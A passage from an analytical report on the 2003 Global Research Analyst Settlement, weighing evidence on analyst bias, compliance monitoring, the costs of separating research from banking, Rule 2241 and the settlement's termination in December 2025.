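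These findings do not prove that review was useless. Only UBS's rule is public. Piorkowski contacted the other banks' heads of research, who did not respond, and the SEC refused his requests for the monitors' reports. If the six banks without an apparent review threshold also reviewed large changes, he was partly comparing reviewed targets with other reviewed targets. Committees might also have made analysts more careful with all their targets, and comparing reviewed targets with unreviewed ones would miss that improvement. These uncertainties do not affect the evidence that analysts avoided review. A bank could make avoidance harder by adding up each analyst's changes over several months instead of judging them one at a time.

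### Monitors the bank could not dismiss

Under Addendum A, the bank still paid its monitor but had limited control over the monitor. Without those limits, it could have replaced one who found too much. As with the consultants who chose the independent research, regulators had to agree to the bank's choice of monitor, and the monitor could take no other work from the bank until three years after the review. The bank also needed written approval from SEC staff to dismiss the monitor.

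The bank had to adopt all of the monitor's recommendations unless it could show that one was impractical or too burdensome, and SEC staff decided if the two could not agree. The SEC's text provides for a single review and a written report, not continuing supervision. Each bank then certified its own compliance in 2008. The reports were protected from public disclosure, so customers could not learn what a monitor had found at their bank.

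The GAO read the reports, which the monitors had generally filed by February 2006. The monitors had examined documents, inspected offices and interviewed staff. All concluded that the banks had effective policies for complying with the settlement and recommended improvements. Two acknowledged that physical separation could not stop analysts and bankers from talking, though their reports suggest that the separation reminded both groups not to.

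### What examiners found from 2005 to 2010

FINRA and its predecessors checked compliance in routine examinations. The GAO obtained the figures for 2005 to 2010.

| Action, 2005–2010 | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Routine examinations covering the industry's research rules | 791 | 309 found deficiencies; FINRA referred 38 for formal discipline |
| Routine examinations covering the settlement | 36 | 8 found deficiencies; FINRA referred none for formal discipline |
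| FINRA enforcement actions over conflicts between research and banking | 10 | 5 against sanctioned banks, 5 against other firms |
| SEC enforcement actions over such conflicts | 3 | 2 against firms, 1 against two research supervisors |

Most of the deficiencies were minor. Five of the eight under the settlement concerned disclosure, such as failing to give the page number where readers could find the disclosures. The other three were breaches of the rules on separation and oversight. At one bank, the review committee had not checked changes to ratings or targets before publication. Another bank told examiners that its firewall had failed for nearly nine months to block electronic messages between research and banking. FINRA was still reviewing that case when the GAO reported.

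The five enforcement actions against sanctioned banks mostly concerned disclosure. Three of the five actions against other firms were for letting bankers influence analysts' pay, the practice the reforms were supposed to end.

FINRA officials and SEC staff cited the minor findings and the small number of enforcement actions as evidence that the reforms worked. But the number of recorded violations depends on both how many occur and what share is detected. Ten cases could mean that regulators caught all of ten violations or one in twenty of 200.

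Some of the figures suggest that detection was weak. Examinations covering the industry rules fell from 221 in 2005 to 65 in 2010, and the number that found deficiencies fell from 79 to 23. The share that found deficiencies hardly changed, from about 36% to 35%, so the drop reflects fewer examinations rather than better compliance. The SEC had no examination programme specifically for the research rules or the settlement, and its staff could not search their database for examinations that had covered the research rules. The counts also do not include the Toys "R" Us presentations of May 2010, for which FINRA did not fine the banks until 2014.

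There is also evidence that the banks did comply. The monitors, who had much better access than an outsider, found working procedures at all twelve banks. The banks sometimes reported their own breaches to the SEC, usually a missing notice about independent research, which suggests that their compliance staff were looking for problems. Most of the market participants the GAO interviewed thought the reforms had helped protect analysts from bankers. The sanctioned banks probably did follow most of the rules that an inspector could check from documents and office plans. The figures are much weaker evidence of whether analysts still felt pressure to please the bankers, because that pressure may leave nothing for an examiner to find.

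## Whether recommendations became less biased

Any remaining pressure from bankers should show in analysts' ratings. Researchers have used databases of hundreds of thousands of ratings to study whether they became less favourable in general, whether affiliated analysts stopped being more favourable than other analysts, and whether investors were better off. These questions can have different answers. For example, if every analyst had cut every rating by one grade, ratings would have been much less favourable overall, but banks would still have favoured their clients as much as before.

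### Fewer buys and new rating scales

Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and two colleagues collected about 438,000 recommendations from 463 investment banks and brokers. The table uses figures from the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004).

| Date | Buy ratings | Sell ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Peak, around mid-2000 | 74% | 2% |
| Middle of 2002 | 60% | 5% |
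| End of 2002 | 45% | 14% |
| End of June 2003 | 42% | 17% |

Buys outnumbered sells by more than 35 to 1 at the peak and by less than 3 to 1 three years later. Share prices fell for much of this period, and Lehavy accepted that the market and the economy probably explained part of the change. But almost half of the fall in the percentage of buys, 15 points out of 32, came in the second half of 2002, when the market had already been falling for two years. NASD Rule 2711 took effect during those months, and Lehavy thought it had played an important role because it made brokers publish their percentages of buys, holds and sells.

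The timing fits other explanations too. Merrill's settlement with New York, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the deal with the other large banks all came between May and December 2002. After newspapers published Henry Blodget's emails, research directors had reason to want some sell ratings even without Rule 2711.

Much of the change was also relabelling. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, found that eight of the ten banks in the original settlement replaced their rating scales in 2002. All the new scales had three grades, in effect favourable, neutral and unfavourable, whereas many brokers had previously used five. Four of the banks switched on the same day in September, the day before they had to start publishing the percentage of their ratings in each category.

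At seven of the eight banks, the share of stocks in the lowest grade rose overnight from under 2% to around 20% or more. At those seven, more than 90% of the stocks given the lowest grade had been rated neutral or better the day before, and more than 40% of the new neutrals had been buys. The banks also dropped coverage of about 12% of their stocks on average, apparently because of the stocks' size and past performance, and not simply because they expected the companies to do badly.

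Under the old scales, brokers had often said "hold" when they meant "sell", and the new industry rules required them to stop. The resulting rating changes for hundreds of companies did not reflect sudden changes of opinion, and investors seem to have understood this. A new rating normally moves the share price in the direction of the advice, but Madureira did not find this pattern for the ratings that banks issued on the day they switched scales.

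Seven of the eight new scales also compared each stock with others in its industry, whereas brokers had commonly used the whole market as the benchmark, or none at all. If an analyst expects a retailer's shares to rise 10% while retail shares in general rise 15%, the retailer could be a buy on a scale based on expected price rises, but it belongs in the lowest grade on a scale that compares it with other retailers. A bank could therefore issue many more unfavourable ratings without becoming more pessimistic about share prices.

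The fall from 35:1 to 3:1 is therefore poor evidence that analysts became less biased. It still mattered to anyone who took ratings literally, because a customer who owned a stock rated "hold" could not tell from the rating that the analyst would have sold it.

Recommendations also became less informative overall after the reforms, according to Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*. Favourable ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and unfavourable ratings became more common and less informative. Some loss is to be expected from relabelling, because an analyst with three grades instead of five can no longer show a strong preference for one of two stocks they like.

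There is some evidence that analysts came to treat major good and bad news more evenly (Chen and Palmon, 2022, *Analyst Recommendations Respond More Symmetrically to Major News After Regulation FD*). Regulation FD, an SEC rule of 2000, stopped companies from giving important news to selected people before the public. Managers could no longer tip analysts off, so analysts had less to lose by annoying them. The improvement may be due as much to that rule as to the settlement.

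### Separating favouritism from general optimism

To remove the effect of a falling market, researchers compare analysts who cover the same stock. The relative recommendation is an analyst's rating minus the median rating of all analysts covering that stock. On an illustrative scale, a strong buy counts as 5 and a strong sell as 1.

| | Before a market crash | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliated analyst's rating | 5 | 4 |
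| Four other analysts' ratings | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| Median of all five | 4 | 3 |
| Affiliated analyst's relative recommendation | +1 | +1 |

The crash lowers every analyst's rating by one grade, so the affiliated analyst stays one grade above the median. A single case doesn't prove bias, because some analyst has to be the most optimistic. But if affiliated analysts are above the median more often than other analysts across thousands of stocks, their firms' banking business is a likely reason. Comparing ratings with the median still doesn't detect optimism that all the analysts share.

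*Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) used this measure to compare the sanctioned banks with other banks. According to Larocque's online summary, which has the same title, the study covered 1998 to 2009 and looked at more kinds of banking business than most earlier research. An analyst counted as affiliated if the analyst's bank had underwritten the company's shares or bonds, or had advised the company on a merger.

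Comparing sanctioned banks with other banks helps separate the settlement's effect from that of other changes. Both groups went through the same crash and press coverage, and both came under the new industry rules, but only the sanctioned banks signed the settlement. If affiliation bias had fallen equally in both groups, the settlement would probably explain little of the decline.

Before the settlement, affiliated analysts at both sanctioned and non-sanctioned banks gave clearly more favourable ratings than other analysts. Afterwards this bias fell by as much as 81% at the sanctioned banks. It remained strong at the non-sanctioned banks, where affiliated analysts gave more favourable ratings and avoided unfavourable ones. Larocque reports that the move from five rating grades to three does not account for these results.

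The small bias left at the sanctioned banks kept shrinking and was gone by the end of the period. It seems to have come from analysts the banks had employed before the settlement. Analysts who joined later showed no affiliation bias. At the other banks, both earlier and later hires were biased throughout the period.

Corwin and colleagues take this as a sign that the sanctioned banks changed their culture, hiring or training. Pay alone doesn't easily explain the pattern, because Addendum A's pay rule covered every analyst from the start, regardless of when they were hired. Analysts hired earlier may have kept old habits, or friendships with executives at companies they had covered for years. New analysts might also have covered different companies, with fewer such ties. But inexperience with the old system can't be the whole explanation, because new analysts at the other banks also lacked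 that experience and still favoured clients.

### Punishment or rules

Corwin and colleagues conclude that the settlement made biased research more costly for the banks that signed it, and that the industry-wide rules were "largely ineffective" at large banks outside it. Their comparison supports the claim about the rules better than the claim about the settlement. The rules covered both groups of banks, so if they had been enough, favouritism should have declined in both.

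The cause of the change at the sanctioned banks is harder to identify. They had paid large penalties and seen their emails in the press. They also had to follow Addendum A, which went beyond the industry rules by requiring separate offices, chaperoned conversations and research committees. Because all of this happened to the same twelve banks at about the same time, comparing them with other banks can't separate the effect of the punishment from that of the new safeguards, or identify which requirements mattered.

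Madureira gives reasons to think the threat of punishment mattered. Each of the ten original banks signed a document describing its alleged misconduct. The document became part of the bank's permanent disciplinary record, and regulators could use it in later cases, so a second offence would be riskier than the first. Madureira also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from January 2004 that smaller firms could be more relaxed about the research rules because overworked regulators concentrated on the largest and best-known firms. If that is right, the industry rules may have failed at other banks because those banks expected nobody to check.

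Europe came close to providing a cleaner test, which would compare firms that face the same rules but different penalties. The European Union's Market Abuse Directive of 2003 included rules on analysts' conflicts. Each country had to write these rules into its own law but chose its own penalties. Dubois, Fresard and Dumontier examined 261,260 recommendations from 13 countries between 1997 and 2007 in *Regulating Conflicts of Interest*. They treated an analyst as affiliated if the broker had underwritten for the company or advised it in the previous twelve months.

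| Share of recommendations | Affiliated, before | Affiliated, after | Unaffiliated, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy or strong buy | 60% | 51% | 46% |
| Sell or strong sell | 7% | 10% | 18% |

Unaffiliated brokers' ratings barely changed after the directive. Countries adopted it at different times between October 2004 and early 2006, so a single swing in the European market is unlikely to have caused the change among affiliated brokers.

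The extra optimism of affiliated brokers almost disappeared in countries with severe penalties, such as France and Ireland, and fell by around 70% in countries with milder ones, such as the Scandinavian countries. The fall was also larger in countries that gave their financial regulators more money and staff. This is good evidence that brokers respond to the risk of punishment, although the sample has only 13 countries, and those with severe penalties may differ from the others in ways that also affect research.

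But a 70% fall is large, and it happened under the milder penalties, which does not fit well with the idea that rules achieve little unless regulators punish firms heavily. The European rules were also weaker than the American ones in one respect, because they did not specifically protect analysts from bankers in the same firm. They relied heavily on disclosure, including of how analysts' pay was tied to banking deals. European law had previously done little to address analysts' conflicts, so even modest rules may have been a big change.

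Sanctions much smaller than the 2003 settlement can change ratings, even without new industry rules. *Changes in Analysts’ Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage* finds that after regulators sanction a brokerage, its analysts lower their recommendations, both in absolute terms and relative to other analysts covering the same companies. They also become more likely than others to downgrade a company after bad news.

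Analysts at other brokers also became less optimistic after a competitor was punished. This makes Corwin and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because the largest research case in history should have frightened the other banks too. Perhaps it did, and those banks cut their ratings of clients and non-clients alike but still favored clients.

The GAO reviewed the research available by 2012 and jointly credited the settlement and the industry rules with improving recommendations. Later evidence supports giving more credit to the settlement, including some to its penalties. It doesn't justify dropping the safeguards and relying on fines, because nobody has observed a large bank that paid the penalty without also accepting Addendum A.

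### New companies in the United States and Europe

Bankers' influence should be easiest to find in ratings of companies that have just gone public. In *Analysts’ Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023) studied ratings from the first year after initial public offerings made between 1994 and 2014. Their data include 3,732 US offerings and 1,278 in Britain, Germany and France.

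The table compares analysts covering the same new company, so the company's quality cannot explain differences in their ratings. It shows how much more optimistic underwriters' analysts were than unaffiliated analysts, on a five-grade scale. A figure of 0.24 means that about one rating in four was a grade higher than an unaffiliated analyst's would have been. Co-managers are banks that help the lead underwriter sell the shares.

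| Analyst's employer | Extra optimism before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lead underwriter, US offering | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Co-manager, US offering | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Lead underwriter, European offering | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Co-manager, European offering | 0.19 | 0.02 |

Only the first of the figures here for the period after the rules differs clearly from zero, and it means that lead underwriters' analysts in the US became slightly *less* favourable than others. But in the first 90 days after a US offering, co-managers' analysts were still 0.07 grades more favourable. A company pays most attention to its new coverage in those weeks, so a remaining bias would be most useful to a bank then.

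These results seem more encouraging than those of Corwin and colleagues, who still found strong bias at banks outside the settlement. However, the table combines sanctioned and other banks. The sanctioned banks were among the largest underwriters, so their improvement could hide a lack of improvement at the others. Corwin and colleagues also counted clients for bonds and mergers. Banks might have been more careful about new share offerings, which had featured in the scandal, than about other business.

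The US rules took effect in July 2002, at least two years before the European ones. Boissin and colleagues used this gap to study how American banks behaved when they led offerings in Europe before the rules there changed.

| Lead underwriter of a European offering | Before the US rules | After the US rules, before the European rules | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
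| European bank | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

American banks seem to have adopted their new practices abroad as well, while European banks did not change until their own governments acted. A change within the American banks would explain this better than compliance with local law. Fear of another scandal in the United States might also explain it, since an embarrassing email sent from London could cause one too.

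The figures in the middle column are less certain than they look because they rest on only 536 ratings. The 0.25 for American banks is not statistically distinguishable from zero, partly because so few ratings leave a wide margin of error. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that the gap between 0.25 and 0.60 could also be due to chance. The American banks' fall from 0.73 to 0.25 is close to the usual threshold for significance.

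After the rules, underwriters' analysts became less biased in their buy ratings than in their sell ratings. Lead underwriters' analysts issued 24 sell ratings out of 3,247 on new US companies before the rules, and 63 out of 3,350 afterwards. Kadan and colleagues also found that affiliation no longer made a favourable rating more likely, but that affiliated analysts were still reluctant to issue unfavourable ones. The pattern was similar in Europe, where the gap between affiliated and other brokers shrank from 14 percentage points to five for buy ratings, but only from 11 to eight for sell ratings.

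### Whether biased ratings cost investors money

An inflated rating does most harm when investors believe it and overpay. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, concluded that investors were not systematically misled, even during the bubble. Share prices and trading volumes responded to upgrades and downgrades as though investors knew about analysts' conflicts and allowed for them. The size of an analyst's conflict was also unrelated to a stock's performance in the year after the analyst revised a recommendation. If conflicted analysts had been fooling the market, the stocks they supported should have done worse.

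Michaely and Womack found that investors allowed for only part of the bias in recommendations of newly listed companies in the early 1990s. Madureira's results from 1995 onwards suggest the same. Findings may differ between studies because of the kind of company involved. A newly listed company has a short public record, so investors have less information to check its underwriter's opinion against, and the market may correct for bias better in established companies.

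Boissin and colleagues measured how the share prices of newly listed US companies moved, relative to the market, over three days from the day of a rating.

| Rating | Lead underwriter, before the rules | Lead underwriter, after | Unaffiliated, before | Unaffiliated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | +0.4% | +2.2% | +1.6% | +2.1% |
| Buy | −1.3% | +1.6% | −0.2% | +1.7% |
| Hold | −6.4% | −2.5% | −3.0% | −1.7% |

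Before the rules, a company's share price typically fell when its lead underwriter's analyst rated the stock a buy. Investors evidently expected a strong buy and took anything less as bad news. After the rules took effect, they responded to buys and strong buys from underwriters' analysts much as they did to those from other analysts. They still reacted more negatively to a hold from an underwriter's analyst than to other holds, perhaps because they suspected it really meant sell.

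So the market was already correcting for much of the bias before the regulators acted, which limits how much investors as a group could gain from the reforms. This correction also gave some protection to investors who knew nothing about banking conflicts. If professionals' trading keeps a stock at a fair price of $20, a small investor who buys it because of a dishonest "strong buy" rating does not overpay, though the stock may be riskier than the investor wanted.

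The protection fails when the correction is incomplete. Suppose the rating draws in enough small investors to push the price from $20 to $21, and institutions that distrust the analyst sell to them. When the price returns to $20, the small investors have lost a dollar a share to the institutions. An average across all investors would show no loss, so market-wide studies like Agrawal and Chen's are weak evidence about small investors, whom the settlement was most meant to protect.

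The percentages that brokers had to publish could help such investors, if they knew how to use them. Barber and Lehavy's group found that buy recommendations from brokers with the fewest buys outperformed those from brokers with the most by 0.5 percentage points a month, or about 6 points a year. For downgrades to hold or sell, the advice of the brokers with the most buys was better by 0.46 points a month. In both cases, the more valuable recommendations came from the brokers who made them less often. But a customer would have to compare percentages across several brokers to benefit, and few customers had access to research from more than one or two.

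### "Top picks" and finer distinctions

On a three-grade scale, a "buy" covers everything from a stock the analyst mildly likes to the best idea of the year. To distinguish among them, analysts named some of their buys "top picks". Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2020), in *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*, asked whether the label served investors or was another way to please banking clients. They built a database of 3,563 top picks from 113 brokers between 1999 and 2016, according to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*.

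Analysts' top picks were more likely than other buy-rated stocks to be banking clients, but they were still better investments. Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst "Top Picks" Informative?*, estimate that a portfolio of top picks earned an abnormal return of 17.6% a year. That figure is an average over the whole sample before trading costs, so an investor who followed the picks would probably have earned less.

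A label such as "top pick" can favour clients and still be informative if analysts use it honestly most of the time. Suppose an analyst names ten top picks. Eight are chosen on merit and beat the market by 20%, and two are chosen to please clients and only match it. The ten together still beat the market by 16%, which could easily be better than the analyst's ordinary buys. Clients would be over-represented, but the list would still be worth following, though less so than a list of the eight.

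An investor who could spot the two favours would do even better. *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that institutions could tell good top picks from bad ones, but individual investors could not. Bad picks were more likely to reflect the analyst's strategic aims. They also hurt the analyst's career, which gave analysts some reason not to misuse the label. Some of the clients may also have chosen the bank because its analyst already viewed them favourably.

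Relative recommendations can also miss favouritism shown through top picks. If a bank rates a client and a non-client "buy" but names only the client a top pick, both companies get the same relative recommendation. The 81% fall at the sanctioned banks could therefore overstate the improvement. The size of any overstatement depends on how often those twelve banks gave the label to clients that did not merit it, which cannot be determined from the published results because they pool all 113 brokers.

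## What the separation cost, and why the settlement was ended

Before 2003, a bank could justify a star analyst's pay by the deals the analyst helped to win. Addendum A prohibited this, so banks had to pay for research from trading commissions and their general revenue. Critics blame the settlement for driving away the best analysts, shrinking research departments and leaving many small companies without coverage. These criticisms became part of the case for ending the settlement, and a court ended it in December 2025.

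### Star analysts leave the banks

At the bank whose payroll Groysberg and colleagues studied, the median bonus fell from $940,007 in 2001 to $450,000 in 2005. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* (2015), a Wharton School paper, links lower pay to the departure of analysts on *Institutional Investor*'s All-Star list. It cites Guan, Lu and Wong, who found that analysts at investment banks became more likely to leave sell-side research after the settlement, and that the increase was significantly larger for All-Stars. Banks apparently could not keep them by offering promotions or transfers, and jobs with fund managers became much more attractive.

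The settlement probably explains only part of the fall in pay. In the same payroll records, an average share offering was worth 7.5% of an analyst's pay. An analyst would have had to lose credit for about eight offerings a year to account for the whole 44% fall in median pay at that bank, and few analysts are likely to have had that many in an ordinary year. Stock market activity had also declined since 2001, and hedge funds were growing and competing for the same people. The settlement would explain more of the fall in the All-Stars' pay if they had worked on more deals than their colleagues.

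The Wharton paper also estimates how the departures affected underwriting. It treats each bank's business in each industry as a separate group and compares changes at groups that lost All-Stars with changes at other groups. Groups that lost All-Stars won a smaller share of later offerings, especially IPOs, and the loss was larger where the All-Stars had been better. Companies that went public through these groups also faced a higher cost of capital, which means they raised less money for the stake they sold. This effect was strongest for companies that were hard to value.

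The paper attributes the higher cost to inferior research, since investors who know less about a company will pay less for its shares. But a star analyst's enthusiasm could also have pushed offering prices above what the shares were worth, in which case companies lost a benefit that investors had been paying for. Companies that are hard to value would be affected most under either explanation, because analysis and hype both matter more when investors have little other information. Likewise, some of the business the banks lost may have come from companies that had chosen an underwriter to get a famous analyst's support, which is what the regulators wanted to stop.

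Some evidence suggests that research did get worse. According to the GAO, Guan, Lu and Wong found that investment banks' earnings forecasts became less accurate after the reforms relative to other analysts' forecasts. Lost talent would explain this, but so would the loss of the inside view that analysts used to get by working on deals.

The settlement may also have strengthened a conflict that it did not address. Analysts who cover bank shares are rating companies that might one day hire them. Serafeim and Wu (2017) found that these analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic for a possible future employer and their last was relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast makes it easier for the bank to beat earnings expectations. The analysts who showed this pattern most were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. The pattern became stronger after the settlement,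 possibly because a job offer from a better bank mattered more once analysts could no longer earn large bonuses from deals.

### Less research on small companies

The trade publication IR Impact described the settlement as "killing the business model" of much equity research. But falling commissions had already damaged that model for small companies. Suppose an analyst costs a bank $600,000 a year, including support staff, and covers 15 companies, which works out to $40,000 per company. Suppose also that the bank's customers trade 500,000 shares a year in one small company.

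| Invented source of income | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions at a typical rate before 1975 | 500,000 shares at 25 cents | $125,000 a year |
| Commissions at a low modern rate | 500,000 shares at 2 cents | $10,000 a year |
| Underwriting one share offering | 7% of $50 million | $3.5 million once |

Commissions at the old rate are three times the cost of the coverage, but at the modern rate they are only a quarter of it, and the bank loses $30,000 a year unless it counts the underwriting fee. That fee would pay for the coverage for more than 80 years.

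Addendum A barred the bank from considering that fee when deciding whether to cover an individual company, but the bank could still cover every company it took public. The settlement should therefore have reduced coverage mainly of small companies that a bank had not taken public but hoped to win as clients. This loss is smaller than a count of the missing reports would imply, because a bank hoping for a fee has a reason to praise the company. But even a flattering report may contain useful facts about a company that nobody else follows.

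In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, cites a 2022 study by SEC staff confirming that fewer companies had research coverage, with the greatest losses among smaller ones. He attributes the trend to "a variety of factors". Others blame regulation more directly. In *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda argued that it was "not a coincidence" that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004. The American Securities Association, a trade group, said in *Revisiting SEC's Global Research Analyst Settlement Will Help Make IPOs Great Again* (2025) that the decline in research on small companies was "directly tied" to the settlement's unintended consequences.

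Uyeda's statement and the timing he cites don't separate the settlement's effects from those of other events after 2004. The financial crisis reduced the commissions investors could use to pay for research. The settlement also bound only twelve firms, several of which later merged or failed, and other firms were free to cover any company the twelve had dropped. If the settlement was a major cause, coverage of small companies should have fallen more at the twelve than at similar banks outside the settlement. That comparison would be much better evidence than the overall decline. Some cuts also came too early for the settlement to explain, since Madureira found that banks stopped covering about 12% of their stocks when they changed their rating scales in 2002.

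European rules came too late to explain most of the decline. From January 2018 the European Union required fund managers to pay for research separately from trading, so they had to decide what each broker's research was worth. Uyeda noted in his 2024 SEC speech, *Investment Research, Revisited*, that American law lets managers pay for both together from their clients' commissions. American brokers that sell research to European managers therefore have to satisfy both sets of rules, which Uyeda says sometimes conflict. The European rules could have made research less profitable in recent years, but not in the decade after 2004.

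The evidence linking the settlement to the departure of star analysts is therefore stronger than the evidence linking it to the shortage of small-company research. The evidence on smaller research budgets is somewhere in between, because separation removed one reason to spend money on analysts, but low commissions would have put pressure on those budgets anyway.

### From the JOBS Act to Rule 2241

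Congress was worried about the falling number of public companies when it passed the JOBS Act in April 2012. The law relaxed research rules for "emerging growth companies", broadly those going public with less than $1 billion in annual revenue. Banks could publish research on such a company around the time of its offering, without waiting for a quiet period to end. Regulators could no longer bar an analyst from meetings with the company's managers just because bankers were present. Analysts still could not use those meetings to solicit business.

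The JOBS Act did not change the court judgments that contained Addendum A, so the sanctioned banks remained under those restrictions even though other banks could now send an analyst and a banker to the same meeting with a small technology company. The Act would not have permitted the Toys "R" Us presentations, because the retailer's sales were far above the limit and the retailer was using them to choose underwriters.

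Three months earlier, the GAO had criticised treating sanctioned banks differently from others. Investors might get different protection depending on which bank had written a report, so the GAO recommended that the SEC formally assess whether to turn the settlement's remaining terms into rules for everyone. The SEC agreed. FINRA was already working on a new rule, based partly on 2005 recommendations from the self-regulators' staff. FINRA adopted Rule 2241, with the SEC's approval, in 2015.

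Rule 2241 applies to the whole industry but leaves firms more discretion than Addendum A did. The table compares it with Addendum A's original terms.

| Subject | Addendum A | Rule 2241 | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Twelve at first, fewer after mergers and failures | Those that remain and more than 250 others | Rule 2241 |
| Talks between analysts and bankers | Banned except for listed purposes, many needing a chaperone | Information barriers required; chaperones optional | Addendum A |
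| Analysts' pay | No link to banking revenue except through the whole firm's results | No pay for contributions to banking; bankers have no say | Addendum A |
| Research budget | Set outside banking, without regard to particular banking revenues, and reviewed yearly by an independent committee | Set by senior managers outside banking | Addendum A |
| Early release of research to favoured clients | Not covered | Banned | Rule 2241 |
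| Conflicts unrelated to banking | Not covered | Firm must identify and manage any that are material | Rule 2241 |

The difference on pay is small but has practical consequences. Addendum A prohibited a bank from raising every analyst's bonus when its underwriting revenue rose, even if the analysts hadn't helped with any deals. Rule 2241 may allow such bonuses because its ban covers pay for an analyst's contributions to banking, although it also requires firms to disclose pay linked to banking revenue.

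The ban on early release would have applied directly to Goldman Sachs if its analysts had given selected clients a report before others. The duty to manage other conflicts is potentially Rule 2241's greatest advantage. Addendum A did little about executives who cut off critical analysts or commissions that reward optimism, whereas Rule 2241 requires firms to manage these conflicts if they are material. But each firm decides how to manage them, so the protection depends on how hard the firm looks for conflicts and how closely FINRA checks.

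Rule 2241 exempts firms with very limited investment banking from some of its provisions, but Cook notes that key requirements on information barriers, solicitation and pay still apply to them. None of the settlement firms came close to qualifying for the exemption.

By 2025 the settlement firms were following both Rule 2241 and the parts of Addendum A that the court had left in place in 2010, mainly those on separate offices, chaperoning and review committees. The pay rule was no longer part of the addendum.

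### The banks return to court

The two smallest firms in the settlement acted first. On 25 June 2025, Piper Sandler and Stifel Financial, the successors to Piper Jaffray and Thomas Weisel Partners, asked the federal court in Manhattan to release them from restrictions they called "onerous". According to Jonathan Stempel of Reuters, they argued that most of their mid-sized rivals were bound only by the looser industry rules, while the large banks under the settlement had many more clients and were better known. The firms also argued that compliance costs meant some banks could not afford to research smaller companies.

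The other settlement firms filed their own motion on 5 December. They relied mainly on Rule 2241 and argued that having two sets of rules created costs without protecting investors any better. In 2012, the GAO had cited the same inconsistency as a reason to consider extending the settlement's terms to all firms. Either change would have made the rules consistent, so consistency alone was not a reason to choose the weaker rules.

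According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the banks gave three examples of harmless contact that the settlement prohibited:

- a banker asking an analyst for the dial-in details of a public research call
- a banker listening silently to an analyst's call with a company's managers
- a banker telling an analyst that an investor or corporate client would like an introduction

Prohibiting the first served no useful purpose. The other two are less obviously harmless. An analyst may avoid difficult questions when the company's banker is listening, and when a banker passes on a request, the analyst learns which companies the bank wants to please. Rule 2241 allows such contact if the firm manages the conflict effectively, so the rule depends on the firm recognising the conflict.

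The SEC consented to both motions on 5 December, the day the second one was filed. In its notice to the court, it explained that Addendum A had anticipated such changes and that Rule 2241 addressed "the same issues and concerns". It did not compare the addendum's terms with the rule's there, or discuss whether research had become less biased. The SEC had resisted a similar request in 2009, before Rule 2241 existed.

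The court quickly approved the changes, granting Piper's and Stifel's request on 8 December, according to the Piper docket in NYU SEED, New York University's database of securities enforcement cases. On 16 December Judge Jennifer Rochon granted the other firms' motion and terminated what remained of Addendum A, according to the NYU SEED entry for Merrill Lynch. Unlike in 2010, the judges did not keep the chaperoning rule.

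### The dispute over chaperoning

Arthur Levitt, who chaired the SEC from 1993 to 2001, argued in *The Wall Street Journal* on 21 December that the settlement was still necessary. His article, "The SEC May Make Wall Street Analysts Corrupt Again", focused on mandatory chaperoning. He had been more critical of the settlement in 2003, when he said in an interview for Frontline's *The Wall Street Fix* that it meant little without a complete separation of research from banking. The two positions are consistent, since someone who thought the original barrier too weak would probably oppose weakening it further.

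Cook replied that the industry rules protect investors without a "one-size-fits-all chaperoning requirement". Bankers still cannot supervise analysts, review their draft reports or influence their pay, and firms can use chaperones where appropriate. Two SEC directors, Jamie Selway and Keith Cassidy, also defended the decision, calling the settlement a "provisional" measure and the current rules "broader in scope" and "more enforceable in practice", according to the lawyer Steven Lofchie in *SEC Directors Defend Expiration of Global Research Analyst Settlement*.

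The defenders are right that the regulators never intended the settlement to be permanent. After five years, however, the firms could only ask for changes to the rules on separation, so Lofchie is wrong that the whole settlement was to expire then. NASD and the NYSE already had rules on analysts' conflicts in 2002, and regulators still imposed stricter terms on the sanctioned banks. The settlement therefore did more than fill the "temporary regulatory gap" that Abby Rudzin, a lawyer for some of the banks, describes in O’Melveny's *SEC Eases Decades-Old Wall Street Analyst Restrictions* (2025).

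Some of the protections the defenders cite are also older than they suggest. Uyeda lists Regulation AC among developments since 2004, but the SEC adopted it in February 2003, two months before the final settlement. The sanctioned banks had to follow it alongside Addendum A from the beginning. The major new protection was Rule 2241, which the banks had also been following since 2015. Ending the settlement therefore removed a layer of protection without adding a new one.

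Uyeda's argument about procedure is stronger. Regulators negotiated Addendum A with the banks they were punishing, without public comment or normal rulemaking. Every change to the addendum needed a court order, whereas FINRA can revise Rule 2241 after consultation, which makes the rule easier to correct when it proves too strict or too weak.

The defenders are right that the settlement covered few firms, but this point is less persuasive. The twelve firms included many of the largest underwriters, so they handled a disproportionately large share of the business. Narrow coverage was also a reason to extend the useful terms to other banks.

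Both sides cite the Toys "R" Us case. Levitt used an analyst at a bank outside the settlement to illustrate the danger. Cook answered that analysts at several settlement banks had done the same thing, and that FINRA had punished both groups under its own rules. He is right that the settlement did not prevent the misconduct, but neither did the industry rules, which by then were the only rules banning analysts from pitches. The case is good evidence that FINRA could punish such conduct without the settlement, though slowly.

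Cook adds that the SEC and FINRA brought none of their research cases under the settlement. The GAO does mention two FINRA actions before 2011 against sanctioned banks that had broken the settlement's requirement to tell customers about independent research. FINRA may have charged these as breaches of its own rules, but the settlement created the duty. The lack of other cases could mean that chaperoning was unnecessary, or that it stopped conversations that would otherwise have led to cases.

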